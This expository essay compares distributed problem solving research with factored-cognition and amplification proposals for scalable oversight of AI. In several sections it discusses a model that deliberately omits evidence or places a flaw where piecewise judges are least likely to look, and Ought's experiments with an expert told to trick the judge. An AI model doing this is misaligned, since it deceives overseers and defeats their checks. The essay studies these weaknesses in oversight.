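# Splitting problems and recombining answers: what distributed problem solving shows about factored-cognition oversight of AI

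## What distributed problem solving and factored cognition each propose

Distributed problem solving, a branch of artificial intelligence that dates from the late 1970s, studies how a group of separate problem solvers can divide a problem, work on the parts and combine their results into one answer. Factored cognition comes from AI safety. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, introduced it in 2018 as a way of doing difficult thinking in many small tasks, each simple enough that a person could do or check it without knowing the whole problem.

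AI safety researchers took an interest in splitting problems because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Someone who can't judge a two-hundred-page analysis might still be able to judge any one paragraph of it. Whether that helps depends on how the judgements are recombined, a problem that distributed problem solving has studied for decades through theory and experiment. But the field is an imperfect precedent for AI oversight, because the people who built its early networks designed every program in them and could assume that all the programs shared a goal.

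### Cooperating programs

Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill, who built some of the first such systems at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, trace their work partly to a 1976 suggestion by Robert Kahn of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Kahn was exploring packet radio, a forerunner of WiFi, and proposed spreading cheap microprocessors over an area to interpret sensor readings together. The radio links had too little capacity for the processors to send each other all their readings, so each would have to interpret its own as best it could and pass on only its conclusions.

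Limited expertise is another reason to split a problem. Durfee, Lesser and Corkill (1989), in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, give the example of designing a house. One node (the field's word for any solver that has part of the problem) knows about the strength of materials, another about the space that rooms need, and others about plumbing and wiring. No node can design the house alone, and the nodes have to coordinate because their parts must fit together, as when pipes run through walls. Randall Davis and Reid Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, add a reason that they admit is more speculative, and that is the closest to the one behind factored cognition: some tasks seem hard because they are "too big" to contemplate all at once.

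*Frameworks for Cooperation in Distributed Problem Solving*, another 1981 paper by the same two researchers, divides the work into three phases. In the first, decomposition, the system splits the problem, and often splits the pieces again, until it reaches "kernel subproblems" that a single node can solve without further splitting. The nodes then solve these subproblems. In the last phase, answer synthesis, the system combines the results, sometimes in several layers, into an answer to the original problem. Edmund Durfee's *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* (1999) adds a fourth step, allocation, between splitting and solving, to decide which node gets which piece.

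The field's standard example is a network of sensors that must produce one map of vehicle traffic over a wide area. No single sensor can cover the area, so decomposition divides it into regions and divides the work in each region into detecting signals and interpreting them. Allocation assigns these tasks to nodes with the right location and equipment. Each node then works out what it can about the vehicles nearby, and synthesis combines the local maps into one. Durfee notes that results usually go back to the node that decomposed the problem, since it has the best information about how the pieces fit together. A decomposition that looks sensible can fail at allocation because no free node can do one of the tasks, and the node that produced it then has to try another. Durfee calls the relation between decomposition and allocation extremely complex and thinks researchers have given it too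 little attention.

The amount of work that synthesis takes varies widely. Smith and Davis contrast two cases in their paper on frameworks. In traffic-light control, a node at each intersection controls the lights to keep cars flowing through it. The nodes may need to communicate, but there is nothing to assemble afterwards, because the problem is solved once every intersection runs smoothly. The other case is CONGEN, a chemistry program that takes the formula of an unknown substance and some molecular fragments it must contain, and lists every structure consistent with both. CONGEN first treats each fragment as a single atom, which makes the structures much easier to generate. It then has to put the real fragments back in, and because a fragment can often attach in many ways, this synthesis takes up a sizeable part of the computation.

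If an AI model's work is like traffic-light control, a supervisor who has checked the pieces has more or less checked the whole. But if it is like CONGEN, much of the work, and so much of the room for mistakes, is in a phase that checking the pieces does not cover.

### Sharing tasks and sharing results

Nodes can cooperate by task sharing, where one node takes over a subtask from another and returns a finished result. The best-known scheme for this is the contract net. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes it in full. A node with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions a node must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they receive and bid on one that suits them. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract. The winning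 node, now a contractor, may split its task further and become a manager in turn. In Smith's simulated sensor network, managers and bidders both influence who gets each task, and there is no central controller. The managers, which are processors without sensors, choose contractors that are spread evenly over the area and have a good mix of sensor types. Because long links cause trouble, each sensor node waits until just before a deadline and then bids to the closest manager it has heard from.

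Task sharing is enough to set up the sensor network, but Durfee argues that it isn't enough to run it. Vehicles drive from one region into the next, so whether the work in two regions is connected depends on where the vehicles go, and nobody knows that when the work is split. The nodes have to discover the connections as they work, so they need result sharing, in which they exchange partial, tentative results before they have finished. For example, a node that detects what may be a truck near its boundary can send that fragment of a track to its neighbour, which then looks for the continuation. If the neighbour finds one, both maps improve. If there is none, the first node has probably been following noise. Lesser and Corkill's "functionally accurate, cooperative" (FA/C) systems take this furthest, with nodes that work from incomplete data, exchange results that may be wrong and still converge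 on an acceptable answer.

Result sharing can also increase confidence in an answer. Durfee likens it to students who solve an exercise separately, then compare answers and become more confident if they agree. The added confidence is justified only if they really did work separately.

### An overseer who knows less than the worker

Factored cognition starts from a different difficulty, which is that non-experts can struggle to judge experts' answers. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, illustrated this in a 2019 talk with a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. Suppose the many experts who could help, human or machine, try only to get the highest score for their answers, either as money or as the reward signal that trains a machine-learning model. One expert advises against surgery because of possible complications. Another advises in favour because the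 operation pays for itself over ten years. Both answers look fine to someone who knows little about eyes.

A person who asks an expert for advice usually lacks the knowledge needed to check the expert's reasoning. Checking the outcome is easy for a game of Go, where anyone can see who won, but the consequences of a medical or charitable decision may take ten years to appear and may be hard to interpret even then. Stuhlmüller's plan is to build a chain of questions, starting with smaller ones whose answers the person can judge and leading up to the one about surgery. For example, the person can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts to check an answer about which factors they discuss.

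*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Splitting the task into parts is still one of the standard answers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two training proposals, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, as ways of breaking hard evaluation into simpler subproblems that humans can supervise (decomposition) and recombine (synthesis). This approach remains largely a research idea. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

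### Ought's proposal of 2018

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an introduction to the project, opens with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. If the question is about an unfamiliar field of physics, that probably isn't long enough to learn what the words mean. The person then gets 100 assistants, all copies of themselves. Each assistant also has 15 minutes to work, but runs so fast that the person gets its answer immediately. Every assistant gets 100 assistants too, and so on. Ought wanted to know what such an arrangement could do, and what it couldn't do however large it grew.

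In the version for real people, each question has its own workspace and its own worker, who can write notes on a scratchpad, ask a subquestion or reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different worker, who may ask further subquestions, so the questions form a tree. Each workspace has a budget that the worker divides among the subquestions, which limits the size of the tree. Workers see their own question and the answers to their subquestions, but nothing else from other workspaces. They have only a short time, perhaps 15 minutes.

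These limits are meant to keep anyone from building up an understanding that is never written down, even if they seem perverse as a way to get a good answer. When all the thinking passes through short written exchanges, a machine-learning system can learn to imitate each step, and people can supervise the steps one at a time. In a December progress update, Ought (2018) described the pieces as "small, mostly context-free" and suitable for supervision by people who don't know the big picture. Nobody can read a large object such as a novel in 15 minutes, let alone paste it into a question, so a message may contain a pointer to it, which workers can pass along without opening it.

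In the terms of distributed problem solving, this is a very strict form of task sharing, with no result sharing between neighbours. Two workers under the same question can't tell each other what they find, so if their pieces turn out to be related, only someone above them in the tree can notice. Durfee argued, using the sensor network, that task sharing alone breaks down when connections between subproblems become apparent only during the work. Much of the reasoning people would want to oversee probably has connections of this kind.

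Some problems do split well. A worker can multiply two large numbers by asking for several smaller multiplications and adding up the results, or can estimate an unknown quantity from upper and lower bounds on its components. The scheme can run any algorithm, so even when one tree fails at a task, some tree could in principle carry out the necessary steps. It remains unclear whether workers with a few minutes each can find those steps. Ought singled out an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook as a hard case. A normal reader would already have solved dozens of easier problems and developed a feel for the concepts that is difficult to put into words. A worker who sees only that exercise lacks this background, and Ought had only a tentative idea of how to supply it in writing.

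### Producing an answer and checking one

The same tree can serve two purposes. In factored generation, as Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls it, the workers produce the answer. For example, if asked to list the nouns in a sentence, they split up the sentence, find the nouns and return the list. In factored evaluation, somebody else supplies the answers and the workers decide between them, such as whether "dog" or "cat" is a better reply to the question about nouns.

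Ought began with generation and switched to evaluation in March 2019. Rebuilding a model's abilities out of 15-minute tasks has little point if the model can already write good answers. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Generation had also turned out to need extremely large trees for any task of interest. In training, a model can learn from a comparison which of two answers is better, whereas a demonstration gives it only one good example.

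Distributed problem solving mostly concerns producing answers. Durfee and colleagues do include among its goals that nodes verify one another's results, but the nodes do this by deriving the results again with their own expertise. An overseer who could do that would have little need for help. Evidence that cooperating programs can build a map therefore doesn't directly support the claim that a weak judge can check one.

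A made-up example shows how checking by parts would go. A sixty-page research report concludes that a tutoring programme improved children's reading. An AI model has read the report and vouches for the conclusion. The overseer has no time to read it, so the model breaks its case into three subclaims:

- The tutored children scored higher at the end of the year than the untutored ones.
- The two groups read equally well at the start.
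- Nearly all the children in both groups took the final test.

The model puts a short quotation from the report under each subclaim. One judge gets the second subclaim and its quotation and answers a single leaf question (one that nobody splits further): given this passage, how likely is it that the groups read equally well at the start? Two more judges do the same for the other subclaims. A fourth judge sees only the conclusion and the three subclaims, without the quotations, and estimates how likely the conclusion is if all three subclaims are true. Ought (2020) used this arrangement to check claims about film reviews and combined the judgements with a "weakest-link" rule, which accepts the conclusion only if the judges find every step likely to be valid.

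Suppose an appendix mentions that the tutors used passages from the final test as practice material. The three subclaims are still true, the quotations are accurate, and the fourth judge has made a reasonable estimate from the information on the screen. But the verdict is wrong, because nobody's piece contains the fact that undermines the conclusion. Ought's design has a partial remedy. A second expert, who has also read the whole text, can attach contrary quotations to any step, so a sentence from the appendix might reach a judge. This works only if the second expert finds the sentence and it makes sense by itself.

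### Whether the worker wants to help

In the tutoring example, the model may have missed the appendix or left it out on purpose. Researchers in distributed problem solving hardly had to consider the second possibility. Davis and Smith explain why by comparing their subject with ordinary distributed processing, in which a company might link the machines that do its payroll, order entry and process control. Those applications have separate purposes, so the designer has to find compromises between them. A distributed problem solver has a single task, and its nodes have no other role. Cooperation can therefore mean "benevolent problem solving behavior", and the research question is how "willing entities" can become an effective team. This benevolence assumption allows for nodes that are ignorant or mistaken, but not nodes that work against the others.

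The designs rely on nodes being willing to cooperate. A bid in the contract net consists of the bidder's own description of its position and sensors, and Smith's sample bid contains nothing that would let a manager verify that description. Managers don't need to verify bids from willing nodes, but one deceptive bidder could leave an unnoticed gap in the map.

Durfee states the premise a little more loosely. Working together well takes both the desire to do so and the skill, and the field concentrates on the skill. It typically takes the desire as given, because the designers built it into the nodes, because self-interested nodes gain only through joint success, or because something discourages them from working alone. An overseer of a powerful AI model can't count on the desire being built in, and so would have to create incentives like the other two, with a scoring scheme that makes honest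 help the model's best strategy. Ought soon moved in this direction. Its thought experiment also assumes benevolence, since the assistants are "just as capable and motivated" as the person they help. By 2019, its experiments had two experts answering each question, one of them instructed to trick the judge.

For the older field to serve as a precedent for oversight, then, its results would have to support four claims:

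1. A useful split exists. Geography provides one for the sensor network. For a textbook exercise or a long argument, somebody has to find a split whose pieces are small enough for a worker with little context, and there may not be one.
2. The overseer can judge the pieces. A kernel subproblem is by definition something a node can solve as it stands. A leaf question has to be within reach of a person or model that is weaker than the one under supervision and has seen only a fragment of the material.
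3. Synthesis preserves correctness, so that right answers to the parts give a right answer to the whole. Traffic-light control gets this almost for free, and the tutoring report shows how it can fail with every piece in order.
4. All of this still holds when the worker may not be helping. A model that wants approval for a bad answer, and that also proposes the split or selects the quotations, can put the flaw wherever the judges are least likely to look.

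## Theory: when separate answers add up to a solution

The problem mostly determines whether it can be split usefully and whether correct answers to the parts give a correct answer to the whole. Who solves it matters much less. Researchers have therefore studied both questions with puzzles and proofs. Most of this work assumes that nodes cooperate and solve their own parts correctly, so any error in the overall answer comes from how the problem was split.

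### A puzzle that splits perfectly

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Durfee treats the puzzle as the ideal case for distributed problem solving.

Take three disks on peg 1 that have to go to peg 3. The large disk can make that move only when nothing lies on top of it and peg 3 is empty, so the small and medium disks must both be on peg 2. This splits the problem in two, with a single move in between: get the two smaller disks from peg 1 to peg 2, move the large disk, then get the smaller disks from peg 2 to peg 3. Each two-disk problem splits in the same way around the medium disk, and after that every piece is a single move:

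1. Small disk from peg 1 to peg 3
2. Medium disk from peg 1 to peg 2
3. Small disk from peg 3 to peg 2
4. Large disk from peg 1 to peg 3
5. Small disk from peg 2 to peg 1
6. Medium disk from peg 2 to peg 3
7. Small disk from peg 1 to peg 3

One node can plan moves 1 to 3 while another plans moves 5 to 7, without the two communicating. This works because the rules of the puzzle force the position in the middle, so both nodes have it before they start.

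Durfee first estimates how much searching a program might have to do if it doesn't split the problem. If every position allows *b* moves and the solution takes *n* moves, the program may have to look through *b*ⁿ sequences. Most positions in the puzzle allow three moves, and the three-disk version takes seven moves to solve, so there are about 3⁷, or 2,187, sequences. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and the number of sequences has nearly 500 digits.

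Now suppose that a hierarchy cuts the problem into pieces of a fixed size *k*, each of which takes time *f*(*k*) to solve. There are *n*/*k* pieces at the bottom. One level up, *n*/*k*² nodes each combine *k* results, which again takes *f*(*k*), and so on up to a single node at the top. The number of jobs is

*n*/*k* + *n*/*k*² + … + 1 = (*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

Since *k* and *f*(*k*) stay the same as the puzzle grows, the total work is proportional to *n*. With *n* = 1,024 and *k* = 4, for example, there are 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 341 jobs. If there are enough nodes to do all the jobs on a level at once, each level takes time *f*(*k*), and the number of levels is the logarithm of *n* to the base *k*, which is five in this example. The hierarchy therefore reduces the total work from exponential to linear in *n*, and doing the jobs in parallel reduces the time further, to logarithmic.

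Here *n* is the number of moves, not the number of disks. A puzzle with *d* disks takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so anything linear in moves is still exponential in disks. The argument also counts each result as one item to combine, however long it is. The logarithmic figure is the time until the moves exist somewhere in the network, and reading the whole answer still takes time proportional to its length. A recent experiment with language models used twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Reading them at one move a second would take twelve days.

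Durfee lists seven assumptions behind the argument and says that few problems satisfy them. A factored-cognition tree can do without some of them:

1. Each subproblem is solvable independently, and its solution doesn't affect the others. A tree depends on this even more than Durfee's nodes do, because its workers can't warn each other.
2. The hierarchy doesn't exclude good solutions, so the answer it finds is at most a constant factor longer than the best one. For a tree, the equivalent is that workers can reach a good answer through short, separate steps, which is doubtful for Ought's textbook exercise.
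3. The number of levels grows with the size of the problem. A tree needs this because a worker's 15 minutes don't grow. Durfee notes that the subject matter often fixes the number of levels, and then the pieces have to get bigger instead.
4. The ratio between one level and the next is always *k*. This only keeps the arithmetic tidy, and a lopsided tree works just as well.
5. The subproblems are equal in size. A tree needs only that no piece is too big for one worker.
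6. There are at least as many nodes as leaf subproblems. With fewer, the work takes longer but comes out the same.
7. Splitting the problem, handing out the pieces and collecting the results take negligible time. This is false for workers who read and write English. One who asks ten subquestions in 15 minutes has 90 seconds for each, including the time to think of it.

### Goals that undo each other

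Independence is the assumption that fails most often, and it can fail with only three blocks. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER built such towers in the early 1970s. As Korf (1985) recounts in *Macro-Operators*, HACKER first treated the subgoals as independent and then had to debug the resulting plans.

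Each subgoal is easy alone. To get A onto B, the arm puts C on the table and then puts A on B. To get B onto C, it picks up B and puts it there. But whichever subgoal the arm achieves first, it has to undo that one to achieve the other. If it gets A onto B first, it must take A off before it can move B. If it gets B onto C first, A is at the bottom of a pile of three, and the arm must take B and C off to reach it.

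The shortest solution has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The separate plans contain the same three moves, but the single move of one plan has to go between the two moves of the other. A parent node that receives both plans can work out this order. Durfee describes a method, adapted from work by Michael Georgeff, that compares actions from different plans in pairs and checks whether either could come first. Only one order is possible here, because putting A on B covers B, which has to move before then, and B's move onto C covers C, which has to move earlier still.

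Longer plans take the parent much more work to merge. Two plans of ten actions each have 184,756 possible interleavings, and Durfee warns that listing every situation they could lead to is intractable in general. The method reduces the work by dropping all the actions that can't interfere with anything, so it works well when few actions interfere. It also requires the parent to see the plans. If the workers had replied only that their subgoals were achievable, the parent would have had nothing to merge and couldn't have distinguished this case from one where the subgoals can't be achieved together. For example, if one worker is asked whether the arm can put A on B and another whether it can put B on A, both will correctly answer yes.

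Daniel Corkill gave the three-block problem to two planning programs that could exchange messages. Each took one subgoal and kept a rough model of the other's plan. As they filled in the details, they notified each other of the changes they expected to make. When the program responsible for B is notified that the other will cover B, it can request that the other wait for permission, without any information about how or why the other will cover it. The program responsible for A needs a similar guarantee, since it can't move C once B is on top of C. A few short messages are enough here, but they pass between siblings, which isn't allowed in Ought's tree.

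### When the right order is enough

Korf calls a set of subgoals *serializable* if a solver can achieve them one after another, in some order, without ever undoing one it has already achieved. The two subgoals in the Sussman anomaly fail this test in both orders. Korf points out that this is because of the choice of subgoals, not the blocks. If we add the subgoal that the bottom block, C, should be on the table, the solver can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything. This better split removes the difficulty, so the nodes need no extra messages.

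This kind of repair is hard to apply to Rubik's Cube. The natural subgoals are to get each small cube into its proper place, but every published solution Korf knew of had to disturb cubes already in place, at least temporarily, to position the others. He also tested whether the number of correct parts indicates how close the cube is to being solved. For the 2 × 2 × 2 version, which has 3,674,160 positions, he computed the exact distance of every position from the goal. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. He tried four plausible scores, including the number of small cubes in the right place and orientation. For almost every value of every score, the average distance was within 10% of 8.76. The positions with scores closest to the solved cube's were, on average, slightly further from the goal than the rest.

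Having most of a Rubik's Cube's pieces in place doesn't mean the cube is nearly solved. An overseer who checks a long answer piece by piece will be tempted to treat nine correct pieces out of ten as nearly right. The parts of most questions surely depend on each other less than the cube's do, but the overseer can't tell from the count alone whether that is true of a given question.

Korf's solution was to keep the subgoals and change the steps. A macro-operator, or macro, is a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb finished parts along the way but restores them by the end and puts one more part in place. A solver that applies whole macros can achieve the subgoals in order. It needs surprisingly few macros, because their number is the sum of the numbers needed for each subgoal, whereas the number of positions is the product. The solutions are longer, in the worst case the length of the shortest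 solution times the number of subgoals. Where one piece ends and the next begins matters to a checker, because someone who saw only the first half of a correct macro might see finished parts disturbed but not yet restored.

Korf also notes that any solvable problem trivially has serializable subgoals of the form "move to a position one step closer to the goal". These subgoals are useless because nobody can recognise such a position without a brute-force search or an exhaustive table. Ought's point that some tree can run any algorithm has the same weakness.

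There is also no known fast, general test for whether a good split exists. Korf's macros work on problems with a property called serial decomposability. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* (Bylander, 1992) proved that deciding whether a problem has this property is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most theorists believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Serial decomposability isn't the same as having serializable subgoals, so the proof doesn't cover every kind of split, but it shows that looking for structure in a problem can be about as hard as solving it.

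### When weak connections are enough

Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* gives a weaker condition than independence. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, each room soon settles to a nearly uniform temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone predicting the temperature in one room can therefore ignore the other rooms over a short period, and over a longer period needs only the average temperature of each.

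Where a problem has this structure, nodes can work alone for a while and then exchange short summaries. A designer can sometimes impose the structure on a problem that lacks it. Durfee describes two delivery robots that travel between the same two rooms and might collide in a doorway. They could coordinate every trip in detail, or agree once that each will always use its own door. With the fixed rule they need no further communication, although a robot may take a longer route than necessary.

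Near-decomposability is less reassuring for arguments than for buildings, because a small connection between parts of an argument can have a large effect. A little heat passing through a wall has only a small effect, but in the tutoring report, whether the conclusion was true depended on its connection to the appendix, which was one sentence in sixty pages.

Lesser (1991), in *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving*, calls a split *completely accurate, nearly autonomous* when each node has enough data to solve its piece correctly with little or no contact with the others. Around 1980, designers of distributed systems conventionally split problems this way to reduce communication. Lesser argues that many applications don't allow it, because no division of the problem gives every node all the information, expertise and computing power its piece requires. He says subproblems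 depend on each other either because nodes are working on the same subproblem with different data or methods, or because a larger problem requires their answers to fit together in certain ways. Sometimes merging finished answers can't resolve the inconsistencies between them. In his aircraft-tracking example, the nodes have to revise their separate interpretations together.

### Choices that have to fit

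Distributed constraint satisfaction is the simplest form of the problem of making separate answers fit together. Each node sets the value of one variable and has access only to the constraints that involve that variable, and together the nodes must satisfy every constraint. Yeoh and Yokoo (2012), in *Distributed Problem Solving*, give the example of wireless access points choosing channels. Access points with overlapping broadcast areas must use different channels, so the task is equivalent to colouring a map.

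In their example, three access points all overlap, so each needs a different channel. Point 1 can use channel a, b or c, point 2 can use a or b, and point 3 can use b or c. Suppose point 1 picks c and point 2 then picks b, which doesn't clash with c. Each choice is reasonable locally, but together they leave point 3 with no channel. Only three of the twelve possible combinations work: a-b-c, b-a-c and c-a-b.

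Asynchronous backtracking, an algorithm that Makoto Yokoo and colleagues introduced in 1992, repairs such a clash without a central controller. The nodes have a fixed order of priority, and each sends its chosen value to the lower-ranking nodes it shares a constraint with. A node that has no possible value works out which combination of higher-ranking choices is responsible, and sends that combination to the lowest-ranking node in it. Here point 3 sends point 2 the combination of c for point 1 and b for point 2, and point 2 stores a new constraint that rules it out. As long as point 1 keeps c, point 2 can no longer use b, so it switches to a. Point 3 then takes b, which solves the problem.

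The same messages can show that no solution exists. Suppose all three points have only channels a and b. Point 1 takes a and point 2 takes b, which leaves point 3 with no channel, so it sends back that combination. Point 2 has no alternative, so it tells point 1 that a can't work. Point 1 switches to b, the same thing happens with the letters swapped, and point 1 runs out of channels. Any two of the three points could have agreed, so a point that checked one neighbour at a time would find nothing wrong. Constraint researchers call a problem *arc consistent* when every remaining value passes this neighbour-by-neighbour test. The two-channel triangle passes but has no solution, which makes it a counterexample to Yeoh and Yokoo's claim that a problem which passes with more than one value left has several solutions.

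Another algorithm in their survey, DPOP, avoids the trial and error by having nodes return more than one answer. Before choosing a channel, point 3 sends point 2 a table of the channel combinations for points 1 and 2 that would leave point 3 a channel to use. The table contains five of the six combinations. It omits c for point 1 with b for point 2, which asynchronous backtracking finds to be a dead end only by trying it. Point 2 adds its own constraint and passes a shorter table to point 1. Point 1 picks a channel and sends its choice back down, so that point 2 and then point 3 can pick theirs.

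The number of messages DPOP needs grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, but the size of a message can grow exponentially with what Yeoh and Yokoo call the induced width, roughly the number of outside variables that a message's table has to include. A node whose options depend on ten others with three channels each may have to fill in 59,049 rows. Induced width therefore measures how strongly the parts of a problem are connected. In a chain of access points where each overlaps only with the next, every table includes a single neighbour, however long the chain is.

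### Planning for nodes that see different things

Access points can exchange messages until their choices fit. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies nodes that have to act on private observations instead. At each step, every node observes something and chooses an action based on all its observations so far. The nodes' combined actions, along with chance, determine what happens next and how much reward the team receives. A planner who knows all the rules is allowed to work out every node's policy in advance, where a policy gives an action for each possible series of observations. The question is whether there are policies whose expected total reward over a fixed number of steps reaches a given threshold.

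The answer depends heavily on how many nodes there are:

| Who acts | What they can observe | Difficulty of the planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| One node | The whole state of the world | P-complete |
| One node | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more nodes | The whole state, if they pooled their observations | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more nodes | Part of the state, even if they pooled their observations | NEXP-complete |

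The results for two or more nodes hold when there are fewer steps than possible states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution, possibly an exponentially long one, in exponential time. P and NEXP are provably different, so no algorithm can solve every case of the two-node problem in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

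The proof uses a tiling problem, which is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a large square board under rules about which types may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues construct a planning problem that works like an interrogation in separate rooms. Each of two nodes receives a random square, without learning the other's, and must answer with a tile. The tiles must match if the squares are the same and be compatible if the squares are neighbours. The team is penalised for any violation. The nodes can be certain of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board, so a planner who finds perfect policies has in effect found a tiling. The interrogation lasts only 84 steps even for a board with about a million squares along each side.

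This result concerns only the worst case, and the tiling problem is about as hard as coordination problems get. The proof also treats any imperfect solution as a failure. If two nodes share a tiling of the million-by-million board with a single mismatched pair of squares, they fail, even though the chance that the interrogation catches them is below one in 10²⁴. Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that accepting slightly less than the optimum doesn't remove the difficulty in general. It may well do so for particular problems, but structure in the problem helps more. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, by Goldman and Zilberstein, identifies classes of problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. One case it considers is nodes whose actions don't affect each other's part of the world or what the other observes, a formal condition similar to Simon's insulated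 rooms.

For factored cognition, the result rules out a general, efficient method for instructing separate workers so that their answers always fit together as well as possible. It doesn't show that a particular tree will fail. Unlike the nodes in the interrogation, workers in Ought's scheme can report to a parent, who can compare their findings and ask again.

### When a local conclusion can stand in for the data

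The designers of FA/C systems relied on workers being able to report conclusions without most of the evidence for them. In *Nearly Monotonic Problems*, Carver and colleagues (1996) observe that local solutions can't in general replace the raw data, and ask why such systems still seemed to work.

A made-up case shows what can go wrong. Two sensor nodes hear the same vehicle from different places, and beforehand it is equally likely to be a lorry, a bus or a tractor. From its own readings, the first node gives a probability of 0.5 to a lorry, 0.4 to a bus and 0.1 to a tractor. The second gives 0.1 to a lorry, 0.4 to a bus and 0.5 to a tractor. If the readings are independent, the right way to combine the probabilities is to multiply them, which gives 0.05 for the lorry, 0.16 for the bus and 0.05 for the tractor. The probability of a bus is therefore about 62%. But if each node reports only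 its best answer, the reports are "lorry" and "tractor", and comparing them gives no reason to consider a bus.

Carver and colleagues' proposed explanation is that some domains are *nearly monotonic*. In a fully monotonic domain, new evidence never overturns a conclusion, just as a proved theorem stays proved when mathematicians prove another one. Sensor data aren't fully monotonic, since one more reading can show that an apparent aircraft was only an echo. In a nearly monotonic domain, some partial conclusions are so well supported that further evidence rarely changes them, so nodes can exchange them safely. If the first node had given the lorry 0.98 and the other vehicles 0.01 each, the second node's uncertainty would have made little difference, and "lorry" would have been a good summary.

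A judge who estimates the truth of a subclaim from one quotation is like a single sensor node, which sees only part of the evidence. Whether the rest of the document would change the estimate depends on the subject. It usually wouldn't for a step in algebra. It is much more likely to for a claim that two groups of children were comparable, because a seemingly unrelated paragraph about how the school chose them could reverse the estimate. The judge's confidence doesn't show that the estimate is right, since a judge who has seen only a favourable quotation may be both confident and wrong.

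### What a tree without sibling messages can do

Interdependent problems can still be solved when siblings can't exchange messages, because the parent can relay information between them. Suppose that the three access points are subquestions in a tree, and point 1 has channel c. The parent asks one worker to choose a channel for point 2 and gets b. It asks another about point 3 and learns that b and c leave no channel for it. It then asks about point 2 again, with the failed combination included in the question. Each message between siblings now takes two trips, which is tolerable. But the parent must also notice which detail of one answer matters to another subquestion, which is harder. The list of constraints makes this obvious for access points, but a parent splitting up an argument has no such list and may see only short answers.

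Workers can also reply with more than their single best answer. In DPOP, they send a table of what they would do in each case, and Durfee describes planning agents that send every feasible plan. In the vehicle example, sending all three probabilities would have been enough. Such replies make conversation between the branches unnecessary, but they get longer with every outside fact the answer depends on. A person with 15 minutes can use a table of five rows, but not one of 59,049. So an isolated tree needs a split in which everything that passes between the pieces fits into one workspace, as a single board position does in the Tower of Hanoi.

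Checking a finished answer is much easier to divide than finding one. Once all three access points have chosen channels, one judge can compare points 1 and 2, another points 2 and 3, and a third points 1 and 3. None of them needs to know what the others see, and if all three comparisons pass, the assignment is correct. A proposed plan for the blocks can also be divided, with each judge checking a single move given the positions before and after it. This is an argument for Ought's switch from generation to evaluation.

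It depends on two conditions. The answer has to be fixed in writing before the judges look at it, so that all the judges who examine point 2 see the same channel. The list of constraints also has to be complete, and the three subclaims about the tutoring programme were an incomplete list.

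## Theory: checking a stronger worker piece by piece

Someone overseeing a stronger AI model can't assume that each node solves its piece correctly and reports what it found, as most of the theory of distributed planning does. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for supervising a model on tasks too hard for people to judge directly: amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. All three break the judging into parts. They differ mainly in how much of the question tree a person has to look at, and in what happens when the model tries to get a wrong answer accepted.

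### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with an overseer who can call on copies of an AI assistant. Given a hard question, the overseer asks the copies a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes an answer to the original question. If the copies can call on further copies, the result is a tree like the one in Ought's thought experiment.

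Nobody could afford to run a large tree for every question, so the assistant has to learn to answer without one. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The overseer answers sample questions with the assistant's help, and a program records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. Another model learns from these records to imitate the overseer, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
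3. This imitator, together with copies of the assistant, answers many more questions.
4. The assistant learns to give those answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first the assistant's answers are random, and the overseer has to ignore them. The assistant then learns to answer the questions that the overseer can answer alone. With that help, the overseer can answer slightly harder questions, which the assistant learns to answer next.

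In one test task, for example, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after, say, 32 shuffles. The overseer can look up the effect of one shuffle and so work out the effect of two. Once the assistant has learned about two shuffles, the overseer can ask it twice to get the answer for four, and three more doublings reach 32. Mistakes build up with each doubling. If the assistant is right about 16 shuffles 99% of the time, the overseer will be right about 32 only about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues did find that accuracy fell slightly with each extra level.

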